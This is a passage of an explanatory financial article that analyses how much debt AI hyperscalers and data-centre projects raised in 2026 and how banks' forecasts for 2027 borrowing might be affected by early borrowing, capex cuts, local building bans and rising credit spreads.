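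JPMorgan did better than Goldman. In early August, Spear's team at JPMorgan forecast $317 billion of hyperscaler bonds for the year, 金融界 reported, which is 7% more than the early November total. The team also expected Meta to return to the market after its third-quarter results, and called Microsoft the biggest unknown because it had not sold bonds since 2017. Goldman had judged that Microsoft wouldn't need to borrow that quarter, but was soon proved wrong when Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds.

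Papai's forecast was further off. In his September note to clients, he expected one more hyperscaler bond and a few data-centre deals in the fourth quarter, which would have made it the quietest quarter since the AI buildout began. By mid-October he was warning them that the lull was about to end.

Most forecasters underestimated AI borrowing in 2026. JPMorgan expected $85 billion of data-centre project finance, although it thought the total could easily pass $100 billion if most planned deals went ahead. By mid-November, Goldman had counted $102 billion for buildings alone. In November 2025 Guy LeBas of the wealth manager Janney thought hyperscalers might add 20%, or $120 billion to $160 billion, to the US corporate bond market's net growth of $600 billion to $800 billion a year (Edwards, 2025, *More Big Tech company debt ‘would increase the macro risks’*). Hyperscalers sold about $240 billion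 of dollar bonds in 2026, and very little of it replaced old debt.

Borrowing by the whole AI industry also passed most estimates. Goldman had counted $687 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by early November, Zhao reported. The count presumably starts in January, since it continues one that stood at $489 billion in late July. Morgan Stanley's June forecast of more than $570 billion for the full year was therefore too low, unless it used a much narrower definition.

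The new total also casts more doubt on AFP's $500 billion. Without the $67 billion rush, Goldman's count would have been about $620 billion in late October. If borrowing ran at an even pace after July, the count was about $580 billion at the end of September, the date AFP's figure was supposed to describe. If AI borrowing totals $700 billion to $750 billion for the year, $1.2 trillion in 2027 would be an increase of 60% to 70%.

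Very large deals account for much of the borrowing. By early November, companies had sold 27 investment-grade deals of more than $10 billion each in the US market. Fourteen of them were for AI and raised about $330 billion. With so few deals, a forecast can be badly wrong if two or three companies change their timetables.

### Should early borrowing lower the 2027 forecast?

Lynam gave two reasons for the rush. The five companies had negative combined free cash flow in the third quarter, so they needed outside money. Some were also raising money early that they had planned to raise in 2027, because they knew investors might not always be so willing to lend.

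The two explanations imply different amounts of borrowing in 2027. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, plans to sell $50 million of bonds this year and $80 million next year, but ends up selling $70 million this year. If the extra $20 million was part of next year's borrowing done early, Alder needs only $60 million next year, and the two-year total is still $130 million. If Alder borrowed the extra money because customers paid less than it expected, it still needs $80 million next year, and perhaps more if customers keep paying less than expected.

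Goldman's revised forecast mostly reflects a larger need to borrow among the hyperscalers, because early borrowing alone would not have changed the two-year total. In July, Goldman's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 added up to $650 billion. On 20 October, 华尔街见闻 reported a 2027 forecast of $420 billion, which brought the total to $670 billion. After the rush of borrowing, the total reached $736 billion, combining $296 billion of debt already sold in 2026 with a new forecast of $440 billion for 2027.

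Higher spending explains part of the increase. After July, Goldman raised its forecast of 2026 capex from $750 billion to $800 billion, which adds about $17 billion of bonds if debt funds 33% of capex. The other $29 billion of the increase must come from a larger cash shortfall, fewer share sales or early borrowing. For 2027, bond sales of $440 billion would equal nearly 37% of $1.2 trillion of capex. In August Lynam expected the share to peak at 35%, so Goldman has either raised the share or assumed capex of about $1.26 trillion.

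Microsoft's $25 billion is the clearest case of early borrowing, because the company still had a cash surplus in the third quarter. Meta may also have borrowed some of its money early, since it was worried about competitors borrowing first. Oracle reportedly used up its planned borrowing limit in one morning, five days after announcing its financing plans.

If Microsoft was the only company to borrow early, subtracting what it raised from Goldman's forecast leaves $415 billion for 2027. If the companies raised the whole $67 billion early, subtracting that leaves $373 billion. Even $373 billion is about a quarter more than the debt they sold in 2026, so early borrowing alone can't explain why three banks expect borrowing to fall.

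The companies could also borrow ahead again in late 2027. They will have the same reasons to do so, as Goldman expects their capex to reach $1.4 trillion in 2028. If they borrow as much in advance then as they did in 2026, the two amounts cancel out and the 2027 forecast needs no deduction. A deduction of about $25 billion seems reasonable, but a larger one assumes that the companies will stop borrowing ahead.

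Lynam's $440 billion forecast excludes project finance, which Goldman then expected to add $300 billion in 2027. The combined $740 billion still leaves out borrowing by smaller cloud companies, chipmakers and electricity suppliers. Two weeks later, Goldman raised its project-finance forecast to $545 billion, according to the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网).

### What could hold borrowing down?

On 5 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, in the worst day for technology shares since the pandemic. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and several governorships, and many of the winners had promised to restrict data-centre construction or regulate the industry more tightly. Investors feared that these policies would hold back AI investment.

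Lower share prices can push borrowing in either direction. A company whose shares have fallen raises less money from each new share it sells, so it has a reason to borrow instead. But if the shares fell because investors think the company is spending too much, its managers may build less and so borrow less. Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman wrote in November 2025 that bad share-price reactions "could force managements to reconsider the magnitude of capex growth", as Edwards reported.

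A modest cut in capex would have a large effect on borrowing. If the five companies spent 10% less than Goldman expects in 2027, they would save $120 billion and their revenue would stay the same. They could cut their bond sales by nearly that much, to about $320 billion, close to the 2026 level. Citi, Barclays and Bank of America may have assumed lower capex than Goldman, and a small difference would be enough for them to expect flat or falling bond sales.

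### Local building bans

Goldman's economists doubt that the election will change federal rules on data centres, because a new law would need votes from both parties in the Senate and would have to survive a presidential veto. They think states and towns are more likely to act. Temporary local bans could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity, much of it in Texas, but the economists expect any bans to be short.

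Bans would affect project finance more directly than hyperscaler bonds, because a project company can't borrow against a building it has no permission to put up, while a hyperscaler such as Microsoft can borrow for general purposes. If local bans stopped a third of the affected capacity throughout 2027, they would stop 15% of planned American capacity. Even if all of Goldman's $545 billion were for American projects, project finance would fall by only about $80 billion.

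The credit strategists seem to agree that the risk is small. They raised their project-finance forecast by $245 billion twelve days after the sell-off, when they already knew the election results.

### Dearer debt

In late October, AI companies' bonds reportedly paid a spread of about 115 basis points, compared with 78 for the average US investment-grade bond. The head of investment-grade credit at the fund manager AllianceBernstein said higher costs weren't restricting borrowing, because much of the money for AI infrastructure came from technology companies that care less about interest rates. The rush of bond sales a few days later supported his view.

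中财网 reported that about 60% of the bonds the five hyperscalers sold in 2026 had lost money by early December. The average total return was minus 1.8%, and spreads had widened by an average of 23 basis points. Investors who lost money on these bonds will probably want better terms on new ones.

If the hyperscalers sold fewer bonds in 2027, as the three banks expect, fund managers would no longer have to sell other bonds at a discount to make room for new ones. That could make lenders more willing to lend again, so light borrowing in the first half of the year might lead to heavier borrowing in the second.

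High borrowing costs are a bigger threat to weaker borrowers. Some American data-centre developers were paying up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and up to 10% on high-yield ones by late October, according to 金融界. Earlier that month, investors sold off new high-yield bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power to customers including Meta, and the losses spread to other corporate debt. Lynam expected high-yield buyers to examine closely who had agreed to pay for each data centre's computing power. Borrowing is therefore more likely to fall short of Goldman's $545 billion forecast for project finance than of its $440 billion forecast for the hyperscalers.

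Disappointing AI revenue wouldn't necessarily reduce borrowing in 2027. In her November note, Lynam counted $1.9 trillion of purchases that the five hyperscalers had already committed to, including servers, electricity and computing capacity from other companies. About $685 billion falls due by the end of 2027. The companies must pay it even if customers buy less AI than hoped, though analysts' capex forecasts already include some of this spending. Lynam thinks the main risk of borrowing exceeding her forecast is slow AI revenue combined with growing commitments. She doesn't expect faster revenue to reduce the need for debt before 2028.
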